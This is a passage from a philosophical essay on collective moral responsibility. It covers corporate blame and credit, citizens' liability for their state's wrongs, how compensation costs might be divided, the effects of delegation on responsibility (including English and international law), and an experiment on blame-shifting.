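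Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, makes this idea precise with what he calls the factor model. On this model, a group's moral responsibility must consist entirely of its members' responsibility, "with none left over for the group per se". His direct argument is practical and uses the example of global warming, which none of us causes or can stop alone. If blaming the group had no implications for its members, he argues, none of them would have to change anything, and the blame could not improve what the group does.

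Ludwig, like Zimmerman with his boulder-pushers, holds every participant fully responsible, though one might expect the factor model to leave each member with a tiny share. In his example, a gang of ten men beat someone to death with equal blows. If each were responsible for only a tenth of a death, no one would be responsible for the death that all ten intended. Ludwig thinks each man would be fully responsible even if the victim would have died without his blows, and he extends the view to harms that a group foresees but does not intend.

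Ludwig is not satisfied with the explanation that each gang member is fully responsible because a death can't be divided. He thinks we would say much the same of ten thieves who steal $100 million together, though money divides easily. He also considers the explanation that we must hold every gang member fully responsible because anything less would license collective murder. He replies that if this practical need were the only ground, none of them would really be fully responsible. His reply also counts against Pettit's point about people who organise themselves to escape blame, because the convenience of having someone to blame can't make anyone blameworthy.

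The gang closes the deficit because its members share a plan. The ferry's crew and managers had no plan to sail with the doors open, and most of them didn't foresee it. Ludwig leaves aside the effects of roles, hierarchies and delegated tasks for reasons of space. Those features scattered responsibility at Zeebrugge, so his account of the gang can't be applied to the ferry company without much more argument.

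The practical argument for the factor model also proves less than Ludwig needs. If every manager involved in the disaster had resigned, a finding that the company was to blame would still give their replacements a duty to rewrite the orders and compensate the families. Blame for the group would change what its members do without amounting to blame for any of them, because the new managers would take on only forward-looking responsibility. Ludwig is right that collective blame would be pointless if it required nothing of any individual, but it doesn't follow that the group's blame is nothing more than the blame of its members.

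### Guilt and suffering

The business ethicist Amy Sepinwall argues that companies are unfit for blame because they have no emotions. Blaming someone partly means calling on her to feel guilty, and if she can't, the demand is pointless and perhaps unfair. A company's directors may feel guilty after a disaster, but that guilt is theirs, not the company's. Vinit Haksar raises a related doubt, that a company can't suffer and so lacks something that moral agents have.

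Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that guilt matters for moral agency because of what it does. A guilty person notices that she has done wrong, finds it hard to put out of her mind, and feels moved to apologise, make amends and change. A company can have states with the same effects. Its accident reports may go to the board, the board may be unable to close the matter until someone has dealt with the causes, and its policies may require it to compensate victims even if no court would order it to. If so, Björnsson and Hess think the company has what moral agency requires, whether or not it feels anything.

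Many corporate apologies are written to protect the share price, and a company that merely imitates remorse would not satisfy this account. We can tell the difference by looking at what the company does when making amends is expensive and nobody is watching. Some companies would pass this test and others wouldn't, much as with people.

The functional reply leaves out the feeling itself, which matters more for retribution than for other purposes of blame. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, as retributivists believe, a company can't get what it deserves, and any attempt to make it suffer will hurt people instead, some of them innocent. But demanding reasons, an apology and reform doesn't require anyone to suffer, so a defender of corporate blame can give up retribution and keep these demands.

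In "I, Volkswagen" (2022), Collins argues that the functional account is not enough, because it makes companies resemble complicated robots, and we don't blame robots. She thinks that to be blamed, something must be capable of being aware of itself as a wrongdoer, and that a company has this capacity through its members. Because the company is made of its members, its own awareness can, under certain conditions, occur in a member who is painfully aware of what "we" did. This account gives the company real feelings, but it is hard to say what makes an employee's feeling the company's as well as her own. A captain who is ashamed of his employer might have only a private emotion about it.

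### Whether groups are autonomous enough

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that a group might have all the right capacities, but object to how it got them. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that a person's history affects whether she is autonomous. In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Beth is more easygoing until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two women then think alike, but Beth's devotion isn't her own, because the process bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values.

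Hakli and Mäkelä think groups are in Beth's position. Founders set a group's aims, and its members can change them later. The group never had earlier values against which to test the new ones. It may reason well from its aims, but it doesn't control them, so responsibility should stay with the people who do.

Like everyone else, Ann didn't choose her earliest values, but she has been able to reconsider them bit by bit. Some groups can do this too. A church may spend decades debating its doctrine on divorce under its own rules, with each generation starting from what the last one decided. The members' debate is how the church thinks, so they are not outside manipulators, and it seems odd to say that the debate bypasses the church's capacity for reflection.

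The objection has more force against groups that answer to someone else. If a minister can replace the benefits agency's aims by letter, and the agency has no standing to object, the agency resembles Beth on the morning after, and the state would be a better target for blame. A subsidiary whose parent company dictates its policies is in a similar position. Hakli and Mäkelä identify a real condition on group responsibility, but long-lived bodies that govern themselves appear to meet it.

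### Smiley's alternative

Smiley agrees with the critics that groups lack intentions in the sense the debate requires, because she takes intentions to be states of a conscious mind. She is unpersuaded by attempts to build group intentions out of members' commitments, such as Margaret Gilbert's description of people who jointly commit to doing something as a "plural subject". Such a group still has many minds, whereas Smiley thinks moral agency requires one. Nor does she think people's anger at companies shows that companies can deserve blame, since they may be mistaken or may really be angry with the people in charge.

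Smiley argues that both critics and defenders of group responsibility have assumed one notion of responsibility, which she traces to Kant. Unlike the critics, she doesn't conclude that groups can't be responsible. Under the Kantian notion, blameworthiness is a fact about an agent's will, independent of anyone's practice of blaming. Philosophers who hold it speak of a stain on a person's record or a debit in the ledger of her life. Smiley thinks such language made sense when people believed that God kept the ledger. Without an ideal judge, she argues, we can make sense of blameworthiness only by reference to some practice of blame.

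Other traditions don't rely on the Kantian notion. Smiley reads Aristotle as requiring only that an agent caused the harm and meets the community's standards for blame, such as not having acted under compulsion. She proposes asking whether groups can produce bad things and be blamed for them, instead of whether they can intend. She argues that even causation depends partly on our expectations. The open doors, the sea and the absence of a warning light all contributed to the ferry disaster, but we pick out the missing light as the cause because we expect a ferry company to listen to its captains.

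Smiley's account avoids the puzzle about group minds, but it raises the question of which practices of blame are fair. Medieval towns blamed their Jewish inhabitants for the plague, and the practice was well established. Smiley could say that this blame rested on a falsehood about causes. But suppose a community blamed an unorganised crowd for a crush that its members' movements did cause. The crowd had no way of deciding to move differently, which seems to be why blaming it as a body is unreasonable. This explanation brings back something close to Pettit's requirement of control, though it doesn't require a conscious group mind. Smiley's account is therefore a better reason to relax the conditions for blame than to drop them.

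### What it takes for a group to earn credit

Philosophers have written much less about group praise. When the *Herald* capsized, a passenger named Andrew Parker stretched himself across a gap so that others could climb over him to safety, and he later received the George Medal. The ferry company deserves none of the credit, though his courage reduced the harm it had done. Even if he had been an employee, he would have been acting on his own initiative. For a group to earn praise, the good must result from its own decisions or from routines it set up for that purpose.

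The group's reasons matter as well. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, killing seven people in the Chicago area. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States. Its managers cited the company's written credo, which puts duties to the people who use its products ahead of duties to shareholders. On French's account, a standing policy like this can be the company's own reason for acting. The recall also rescued a valuable brand. The company deserves moral credit to the extent that it would have recalled the capsules even if that had been bad for business. The same test of control applies to blame, and it is just as hard for outsiders to apply.

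A group can also deserve more credit than its members have earned separately. The World Health Organization led the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Thousands of vaccinators did useful and often arduous work in it, but few did anything that would be famous by itself. Much of what was admirable was how the campaign organised their work and changed its methods when mass vaccination proved insufficient. Ludwig states the factor model for benefits as well as harms, although he argues only about harms. If each vaccinator deserved the credit due to someone who had eradicated smallpox alone, the total praise would be far too great. If each deserved only a proportionate share, it would be hard to explain why sharing reduces credit but not blame. An individualist could base each person's credit on effort and sacrifice, but that wouldn't capture the merit of the campaign's design.

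Members' motives make it harder to decide whether a legislature deserves praise. Suppose a legislature creates a generous disability benefit, and every member who votes for it does so to win a marginal seat. The law's preamble refers to dignity, and one might treat that as the legislature's reason, by analogy with French's account of company policy. But if no member cares about claimants, the legislature will probably cut the benefit as soon as it stops winning votes. Although claimants would have good reason to be glad of the law, they would have little reason to praise the legislature for passing it.

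## How a democratic state's responsibility reaches its citizens

When a state pays for a wrong, the money comes from its citizens, including some who were children when the state committed it. Collins (2016) points out in *Distributing States' Duties* that a state can discharge its duties only if people under its authority lose out. Whether citizens also share the blame is a separate question.

In the winter after Germany's defeat in 1945, the philosopher Karl Jaspers lectured at Heidelberg on what ordinary Germans owed for the crimes of the Nazi state. He thought people were talking past each other because they used "guilt" for four different things. A person is criminally guilty if he broke the law, and a court decides that. He is morally guilty for what he did as an individual, even under orders, and his own conscience judges that. All citizens are politically guilty for what their state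 does, and they discharge this guilt by making reparation. Metaphysical guilt comes from failing in solidarity with other human beings, for example by staying safe while the regime murders one's neighbours, and Jaspers left its judgment to God. He denied that a whole people can be criminally or morally guilty, but he held every German politically liable, even hermits and artists who ignored politics, because they too live under the order the state maintains.

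Hannah Arendt, a former student of Karl Jaspers, thought "guilt" was the wrong word for what he called political guilt. In her view, guilt concerns what one person did, and Germans who declared that they were all guilty were in effect helping the real criminals hide. In a 1968 paper she described political responsibility as responsibility for something a person has not done, which falls on them because they belong to a group that, unlike a business partnership, they can't leave at will. People who emigrate only exchange responsibility for one country's actions for responsibility for another's. She thought only refugees and stateless people were free of this responsibility, though theirs was not a privileged position.

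Arendt holds that blame is personal but that all citizens share responsibility for what their state does, and she mostly takes it for granted that membership is enough to make them responsible. Iris Marion Young later called this a mystification, since it ties people to a wrong without mentioning anything they did or failed to do. Most recent philosophers have looked for a link between citizens and their state's wrongs that is stronger than membership but weaker than guilt.

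### Authorisation

Anna Stilz derives citizens' responsibility from the reason people need a state. Following Kant, she holds that everyone has a right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary will. People who each enforce this right as they understand it will end up violating one another's, so they need a common authority to interpret and enforce it. A state that credibly does this acts with its citizens' authority, whether or not they agreed to join. In a 2011 paper, Stilz says such a state must guarantee physical security, subsistence, freedom of belief and expression, equal private rights and a democratic vote. Its citizens then have "task-responsibility", a duty to help repair the harm it does, even if they are blameless.

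Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, tests Stilz's principle with an imaginary Philosopher's Protection Agency. The agency enrols him against his will, collects fees under threat and protects his life more effectively than the police do. It reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbour means to kill him, and takes the neighbour's gun. Stilz's principle seems to imply that Steinhoff authorised the agency and must help pay for the gun, because he would admit on reflection that it protects his freedom. He finds this absurd and doesn't think elections would help, since a restaurant owner who can vote on which gangster extorts money from him is merely choosing the lesser evil.

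Stilz can partly answer that the agency is one more private party enforcing its own view of people's rights, which is the problem a common authority is supposed to solve. But her account covers only acts that could pass for a reasonable interpretation of citizens' rights, which is a more damaging limit. Endre Begby argues in *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) that it therefore applies only to acts that are unjustified but excusable, and that the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Stilz's main case, was not one of them. A benefits agency that launched its software after watching it fail a trial has no excuse either. So the account tends to release citizens from responsibility for the wrongs that give victims the strongest claims.

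### Participation and complicity

Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, argues that people who act together are entitled to a share of the results and must help put right what goes wrong. Citizens act together by paying taxes, obeying the law and voting, which sustains the state's power to make decisions and carry them out. On this view, they share the duty to put things right even if they don't support a given policy or make any difference to it.

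This participation must be knowing, and the citizen must be willing to continue even if she could stop at a reasonable cost, as Collins explains in her review *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*. Someone who never chose her citizenship can meet this test, just as someone born into a religion can be devoted to it. But the test is hard to apply, because a taxpayer who stops paying may go to prison, so we can infer little about her will from the fact that she pays. Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices*, complains that some tests of citizens' responsibility give too little attention to this coercion.

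Steinhoff objects that someone can take part in a group without taking part in everything it does. A soldier who willingly belongs to a battalion has no part in a war crime it commits while he is on leave. Pasternak could reply that general taxation pays for all of a state's acts at once, including the benefits agency's software and postage. Paying taxes seems a weak basis for saying that the taxpayer made the wrongful cuts. It is a better basis for asking her to contribute to the costs, as a club member may have to help pay debts the committee foolishly ran up. The title of another review, *Citizenship as strict liability* (2022), fits this reading, since strict liability means having to pay without being at fault.

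Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) comes closer to blaming citizens. He argues that citizens of a democracy both live under its laws and impose them on one another through their representatives. They can therefore be complicit when those representatives act unjustly. An accomplice need not make a difference to the outcome. For example, someone who keeps watch for burglars is complicit even if they would have managed without him.

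But a voter's intention should matter too. Steinhoff imagines a corporation that has a private army and lets anyone in the world join and elect its chief executive. Two women in Sudan join to vote for the least bad of five candidates. He wins and invades Liberia. It is hard to see what the Liberians could hold against the women, who did more to protect them than people who ignored the election did. Similarly, voting for a party because it promised to cut benefits is different from voting for it to keep out a worse one.

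### Benefit, identity and structure

David Miller's best-known example is an employee-owned factory that pollutes a river. Most of the employees vote against switching to a cleaner process because it would reduce their income. Miller thinks the outvoted minority must help pay for the clean-up, since they had a fair chance to win the vote and they share in the profits. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he extends this argument to nations, whose members share an identity and a public culture and benefit from living together.

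Unlike the factory's employees, who each have a vote and a wage, the members of a nation may have neither. A woman may share her neighbours' language and history while despising their government and gaining nothing from its policies. Someone who benefited from those policies has a reason to give back what she received, but shared identity alone gives this woman little reason to pay.

Young looks at how people sustain unjust conditions in ordinary life. *Structural injustice* credits her with popularising the term "structural injustice", which describes harms that arise when many people act within accepted rules. Landlords, employers and house buyers may together leave a single mother with nowhere she can afford to live, though none of them has wronged her. Young holds that everyone who contributes to such a structure has a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it, and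 that those with more power or privilege should do more. Hobbs (2025), in *Between Activism and Apathy*, argues that there is a limit to the political participation one can expect from ordinary citizens, since not everyone can be an activist.

Young's view helps explain why citizens should care that a benefits system leaves poor people vulnerable to official errors. She left the question of who pays damages to a separate model of liability.

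### Whether citizens are part of the state

In *Not in their name*, Lawford-Smith argues that nearly all ordinary citizens are free of blame for what their state does, including those who support its policies. In her view, the state consists of the government and its employees, who number roughly 300,000 in Australia. She thinks a state that included all its citizens could not be an agent capable of moral choice. Even if citizens regularly decided policy by referendum, their decisions would have the inconsistency that Pettit finds in public opinion. Citizens may share a vaguer commitment, such as to the rule of law, but that is not enough to make a particular policy theirs.

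Only the people who work for the state therefore share the blame. Even a post office clerk is included, though her share is far smaller than a minister's. This is awkward, because the clerk has about as much influence over the benefits agency as any taxpayer. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose her job, whereas citizens have no real choice about being citizens. But choice does not seem to determine who belongs to an organisation, since a conscript is as much a part of the army as a volunteer. It seems more natural to say that the clerk is part of the state but not to blame for the benefits scandal.

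In *We the People*, the philosophers Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether the state usually includes its voters. Both think the case for including them is stronger where officials have less discretion and where citizens deliberate together instead of just adding up their votes, and both accept that Switzerland includes its voters. By this test, a benefits law that voters approved after months of public argument could fairly be called the people's act, but a technical setting that an official chose for the software could not.

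Collins and Lawford-Smith also distinguish being part of the agent that did harm from having a duty to repair that harm. So even if Lawford-Smith is right that only officials are to blame, the rest of the population may still have a duty to repair the harm.

### Dividing 900 million

Suppose a state with 30 million citizens wrongly cuts off benefits to 30,000 families, each of which loses 20,000. The state saves 600 million and uses it to give each of the country's 6 million homeowners a tax cut worth 100. When the error comes to light, a court awards every family its lost benefits and a further 10,000 for debts and evictions, which makes 900 million in all. (The figures are invented, but governments have paid large sums over automated decisions about benefits.)

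The citizens together owe 900 million, but that doesn't settle how much each of them should pay. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares this with a birthday cake. The guests together may have a claim to the whole cake, but deciding the size of each slice requires a further principle. The table gives four ways to divide the bill, assuming that the richest tenth of citizens receive 40 per cent of all income and that 10 million people voted for the governing party.

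| Basis | Who pays | Amount each | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | All 30 million citizens | 30 | Stilz |
| Income | Richest 3 million; other 27 million | 120; 20 on average | Young |
| Benefit | 6 million homeowners; other 24 million | 110; 10 | Miller |
| Vote | 10 million government voters | 90 | Beerbohm |

Equal shares fit Stilz's account because each citizen has the same right to freedom and the same vote, though her account does not rule out using the ordinary tax system. Young claims that people with more power and privilege should do more. If that claim is extended to compensation, it suggests basing shares on income. The benefit scheme can recover only the 600 million that homeowners received. The remaining 300 million compensates for suffering that benefited nobody, so the table shows it divided equally, at 10 each.

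Payment by vote is the weakest option. The ballot is secret, so the treasury would have to take people's word for how they voted, and many would falsely claim to have voted for the opposition. Beerbohm's account doesn't really support it either, because representatives act for all their constituents, not just for those who voted for them.

Pasternak doesn't appear in the table because she ranks several grounds for payment. In Collins's summary, the people to blame should pay first if that is practical, though Pasternak thinks it almost never is. People who benefited should pay before the general public if the state can single them out. If the victims are residents of the same state, that tie supports equal shares. Intentional participation matters when none of the other grounds applies, which is more likely when the victims are foreigners. In this example, the state can identify the homeowners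 from tax records, so Pasternak's ranking seems to favour the division by benefit, with equal shares for the remainder.

Lawford-Smith holds that officials bear blame in proportion to their roles. If they also had to pay, a state with 300,000 employees would need an average of 3,000 from each. This would ruin some clerks and do little to deter ministers.

Collins is sceptical that states spread such costs equally in practice. If the government finds the 900 million by cutting public services, people who depend on them will lose most. If it borrows, higher interest rates will hurt people who need loans. She thinks a division that falls hardest on the poor needs special justification, and that when a wrong has enriched the whole economy, progressive taxation is often a fair proxy for how much each person benefited. These are good reasons to prefer charging citizens according to income when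 the state can't trace who gained.

### Dissenters, non-voters, children and later generations

Steinhoff defends the dissenter with the story of a juror who votes to convict a serial killer. The other eleven vote to acquit, and under local law the deadlock means the man goes free. He kills again. The lone juror surely didn't take part in freeing him and owes the victim's husband nothing. But if the other eleven voted honestly on the evidence they had, they don't owe him anything either, so the example doesn't show that dissent is what removes liability. If the court had bungled the trial and the state owed compensation, the lone juror would pay through his taxes like everyone else, and it would be odd for him to demand an exemption. Dissent therefore seems to be a good defence against blame, but not against paying a share of the state's compensation through taxes.

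Citizens who don't vote are in much the same position as those who do. If liability depended on voting, citizens could avoid it by not voting, while those who voted to prevent something worse would be liable for doing so. On Pasternak's account, most non-voters still participate in the state because they pay taxes and obey the law.

But some people reject the state itself, not just its current government. Collins says many Scots, Catalans and Indigenous Australians may not be willing participants in theirs. By Pasternak's own standard, making them pay an equal share on the ground of participation infringes their rights. Pasternak thinks this can be justified, but Collins is less sure it can be justified to people the state has alienated, sometimes by force. The state could also owe these groups compensation.

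Children have no vote and no practical way to refuse to take part. If 6 million of the 30 million citizens are children and the state exempts them, each adult's equal share rises from 30 to 37.50. But the state can easily undo this exemption by accident if it borrows the money. With a thirty-year loan, a girl who is nine today will have spent most of her working life up to that point helping to repay the debt by the time it is cleared.

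Her case shows why later generations are hard to leave out. Pasternak says that people living today do not share the blame for past wrongs, but she thinks they can share responsibility for harms that persist. Arendt thought that every government takes on the deeds and misdeeds of its predecessors. Miller argues from inheritance that people who keep the roads, universities and wealth earlier generations left them can't fairly refuse the debts. His argument is convincing where there is something to inherit and the victims or their descendants are still worse off, but it doesn't support the idea that descendants should feel guilty.

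### Whether spreading the cost is unfair

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objects to blaming organisations because their members then suffer for something another entity did. A partial answer is that people can suffer from a penalty without being its target. When a court imprisons a mother, her children suffer badly, but the court is not punishing them. However, citizens, unlike the prisoner's children, are billed for the penalty, so the state needs to justify charging them.

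The best justification for making citizens pay is that innocent people will bear a loss either way. If the citizens don't pay, each victim family is left with a loss of 30,000, and if they do, each citizen loses 30. Stilz warns that without citizen liability, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines" that commit grave harms for which nobody has to pay. Steinhoff replies that careless talk of citizens' liability could turn states into "scapegoating machines", and that victims could in principle get their money from someone else. He is right that the victims' need doesn't by itself show that the citizens should be the ones to pay. But the citizens fund the agency that did the harm and share in what it provides, which gives them more reason to pay than strangers have.

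Officials who are to blame should pay what they can first, though this seldom reduces other citizens' shares by much. If ten officials each paid a million, each of the other citizens would owe about 0.33 units less. The size of the total bill matters far more. If the wrong had cost 900 billion, each citizen would owe 30,000, as much as a victim family lost in the original example, and citizens would have a strong claim to a cap or to help from abroad.

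In *On Collective Responsibility*, a talk written in Belgrade during the NATO bombing of 1999, Radenovic (2024) raises a different worry. She thinks people slide easily from "some are responsible" to "all are responsible", and from there to hatred and retribution, while the most guilty can go unnamed. She wants to abandon the idea of collective responsibility altogether. The danger she describes is real, but it comes mainly from treating payment as a confession. A state avoids much of it by naming the officials at fault and telling taxpayers that having to pay does not mean they are to blame.

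### What democracy adds

After its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Iraq paid about 52 billion dollars in compensation, mostly from oil revenue. By the last payment, in 2022, most living Iraqis had been born after the invasion. Many who were adults in 1990 had served in the army or attended rallies, but Pasternak argues that the regime's repression and propaganda left them no real opportunity to reflect on their citizenship, and that they may well have had every reason to see it as forced on them. She would seek compensation from the rulers' wealth instead. Collins asks why policymakers couldn't also confiscate the assets of guilty officials in democracies, if they can find ways to do so with guilty dictators.

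Pasternak relies on surveys in which most citizens of democracies describe their state as an important part of their identity. Collins replies that people can feel attached to a country they would leave if they could do so without too much hardship. Surveys are even less useful under a dictatorship. In one survey, every respondent in Qatar claimed to feel part of the country, a result Pasternak herself distrusts.

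A democracy also gives its citizens some control, although its value is easy to overstate. Pasternak compares joining a collective effort to a gamble in which people give up control and accept the outcome. But Collins thinks people usually join with others to gain control over something they could not influence alone. If she is right, citizens' responsibility should weaken when officials escape their control, for instance by hiding the results of the software trial. No matter how democratic the state is, citizens who never had a chance to learn of those results are not to blame for the cuts.

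Once newspapers have reported the results of a government's actions, citizens of a democracy can write to their representatives, join a campaign or vote the government out, usually at little risk. Subjects of a dictatorship might go to prison for trying. Democratic citizens therefore have a heavier forward-looking responsibility, and those who knowingly ignore it can come to deserve some blame. The two groups differ less in what they owe for past harm. It is fairer to make democratic citizens pay for it because they were free to take part, but a subject of a dictatorship who grew rich on confiscated property should give it back even though she never had a vote.

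## What delegation transfers and what it leaves behind

Delegating work mostly does not transfer responsibility for it, and the reasons are easiest to see in delegation between people. Citizens of a democracy elect a legislature, which leaves most decisions to ministers and agencies, and an agency may in turn hire a private company. If responsibility moved with the work, the company would hold all of it, and everyone above the company could truthfully deny responsibility.

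### The steps of delegation

Suppose the benefits agency has no software and wants to pay a company whose doctors will examine claimants and decide who keeps the disability benefit. The agency is the principal, meaning the one who delegates, and the company is the delegate.

When a company accepts the agency's contract, it takes on a duty to do the work competently, but the agency remains responsible for choosing that company. If the agency took the lowest bidder and ignored the fact that a neighbouring region had dismissed the same company for inventing examination results, it is partly to blame when the company does so again. If the agency checked the company's references carefully but the company had forged them, the agency has an excuse.

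The division of responsibility also depends on the agency's instructions. If the agency tells the doctors to refuse anyone who can walk fifty metres, they have little left to decide, so the refusals are mainly the agency's decision. The doctors are still responsible for carrying them out, since a person may deserve blame for following an order she can see is wrong. If the agency tells the doctors to cut the number of recipients by a fifth, they have to work out how, and they become responsible for the method. But the agency is also to blame if it could foresee that they would meet the target only by refusing people who qualify.

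Principals shed little responsibility by being vague about the method. According to tradition, Henry II of England asked in 1170 whether anyone would rid him of a troublesome priest, and four of his knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. Henry had given no order, yet he later did public penance for the killing.

Once the work begins, the agency has to supervise it. The company controls the daily decisions and knows far more about the claimants than the agency does, so it gains a duty to report problems. The agency can't repeat every examination, but it can recheck a sample and read the complaints. If it stops reading them, it can't use its ignorance of a problem as an excuse. It should do more of both where mistakes would cause serious harm.

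As long as the agency can cancel the contract, it keeps some control over what the company does. If it learns in March that half of all appeals succeed and does nothing until November, it shares the blame for the wrongful refusals in between. A delegation can also be hard to undo, perhaps because the agency signed for ten years or dismissed its own doctors. The agency then has less control over later decisions and is less to blame for failing to stop them, but it had a duty to take more care before signing.

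When a claimant asks why she lost her benefit, the company the agency hired should explain the doctor's finding. The agency still has to explain why it hired that company, what it asked for and what it did about the complaints, and it can't answer those questions by referring her to the company. A principal can openly give up some of its answerability, as a legislature does when it sets up an independent court. A minister may then properly decline to defend a particular verdict, but the legislature must still be able to defend the powers it gave the court and the way it appoints the judges.

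### Why a second guilty person does not help the first

If a woman pays a man to kill her business partner, the killer is to blame because he could have refused. The woman is no less to blame than if she had fired the gun herself. As with Zimmerman's boulder-pushers, one person's blame is not reduced because someone else is also guilty.

Principals often deserve less blame than they would for doing the same thing in person, usually because they knew less or had less control. This reduction doesn't depend on how much blame the delegate deserves. Suppose an agency knowingly hires a careless company, and one of the company's doctors wrongly refuses a claim. The doctor deserves much more blame if he was lazy than if the company trained him so badly that he couldn't have known better. The agency deserves the same blame either way, because it took the same risk for the same reasons.

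An agency can still be to blame when a doctor freely chooses to do wrong in deciding a claim, because the doctor is acting on the agency's behalf. This may seem to conflict with an old legal idea. When courts trace who caused a harm, they often treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain. If a guest leaves the front door unlocked and a burglar walks in, the guest was careless, but the burglar is responsible for the theft. The burglar, however, wasn't acting for the guest. A doctor who stole from a claimant's handbag during the examination would be more like the burglar, and the agency would be to blame only if it had reason to suspect him.

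### Duties that a principal cannot hand over

Liability can stay with a principal that has done nothing wrong. Under English law, an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but not for that of an independent contractor it chose sensibly. The exception is a non-delegable duty. Clyde & Co's *Local Authority* (2013) describes this as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, which goes further than a duty to take care oneself. Despite the name, the principal is free to delegate the work, but it remains liable if the delegate is careless.

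The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon. The council responsible for her school had hired a contractor to provide the lessons. The lower courts rejected her argument that the council was liable for any negligence by the contractor. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they reasoned that the school had done its duty by entrusting the lessons to an apparently competent organisation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let this part of her claim go ahead.

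Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, listed five features of such cases:

- The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who especially depends on the defendant for protection.
- She was already in the defendant's care before anything went wrong.
- She has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or hires someone.
- The defendant has handed over part of the duty it took on towards her, along with its control over her.
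- The contractor was careless in that work itself and not in something incidental to it.

Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three ten-year-olds hurt by the same kind of carelessness in a swimming lesson. One goes to a private school that hires a contractor to teach swimming, one to a state school whose local authority employs swimming staff, and one to a small state school that also hires a contractor. She doubted that an ordinary person would understand why the first two could sue their schools and the third could not.

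According to UKSC Blog, one of the appeal judges had worried that liability would have a "chilling effect" on councils' willingness to offer activities that schools can't provide alone. This is a drawback, but the limits on the duty reduce it. Lord Sumption explained that a school would not be liable for a careless bus driver or for a zoo that pupils visit with their teachers, because the school gives neither of them control over the children. A council can also require its contractors to carry insurance.

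*Woodland* concerns people in someone's physical care, so it would not obviously help a claimant who lost money because of a bad assessment. But she too depends on the agency and has no say in whether it assesses her itself or pays someone else to do it. It seems unfair for her to lose her right to compensation from the agency because it outsourced the work to save money.

International law has a similar rule for states. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (International Law Commission, 2001) sets out when a state is responsible for a wrong. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs of the state but have legal power to exercise public authority. Whatever such a body does in that capacity counts as an act of the state. For example,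 the rule covers a private security firm when it runs a prison. It also covers a railway company with police powers when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

Under article 7, the state answers for these bodies, and for its own officials, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1929 an international commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of a French citizen named Caire. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from him, taken him to a barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their position as officers.

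A state is generally responsible for the conduct of private groups without public authority only if it instructs, directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. Article 5 requires no such control, so a state that gives a contractor public authority can't avoid responsibility by also giving it wide discretion.

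A benefits agency is an organ of the state, so its letters are the state's acts whether a clerk or a program selects the recipients. If the law empowers a private company to decide claims, article 5 makes its decisions acts of the state too. A supplier that merely sells the software probably exercises no public authority, but the decisions are still the state's acts because its own agency uses the software. The articles only determine whose act it was. The act is wrongful under international law only if it also breaches one of the state's international obligations, and moral blame is a separate question.

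Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrong, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but can't recover more than it lost. The same reasoning makes sense for an agency and its contractor. If both are liable for a claimant's lost benefits of 20,000, she should receive 20,000 once. A payment by one reduces what the other owes her, but not how much the other is to blame.

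### Who gets punished for a delegated choice

Principals may nonetheless receive less blame than they deserve. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. A modern consultancy advertised interim executives who could make difficult decisions and then leave, so that the permanent boss would arrive "untainted" by any bad feeling. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote both and test whether delegating a decision also shifts the blame for it.

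In the main version of the experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with five for each person, or unfairly, with nine each for herself and the second player and one each for the two receivers. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who could not refuse. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

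In another version, with 132 students, the first player could delegate to a computerised die instead of a person. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away when the result was unfair. Its first two rows come from the main version.

| How the unfair division came about | First player lost | Second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
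| First player delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person therefore removed more than two-thirds of the punishment. Some reduction may have been fair, because a first player who chose the unfair division made it certain, while one who delegated only risked it. Of the second players who had to decide, 40 per cent chose unfairly. But receivers punished first players more than twice as heavily for delegating to a die that was set to give the unfair result equally often. Having someone else to punish seems to have made much of the difference.

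The rules of the game may exaggerate this effect. Receivers could take at most seven points in total, so a receiver who took all seven from the second player could take none from the first, even if he blamed both fully. This limit affected many people. When the first player chose the unfair division herself, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from her.

First players responded to the incentive, with 56 per cent delegating when receivers could punish and 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly. In a ten-round version, the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

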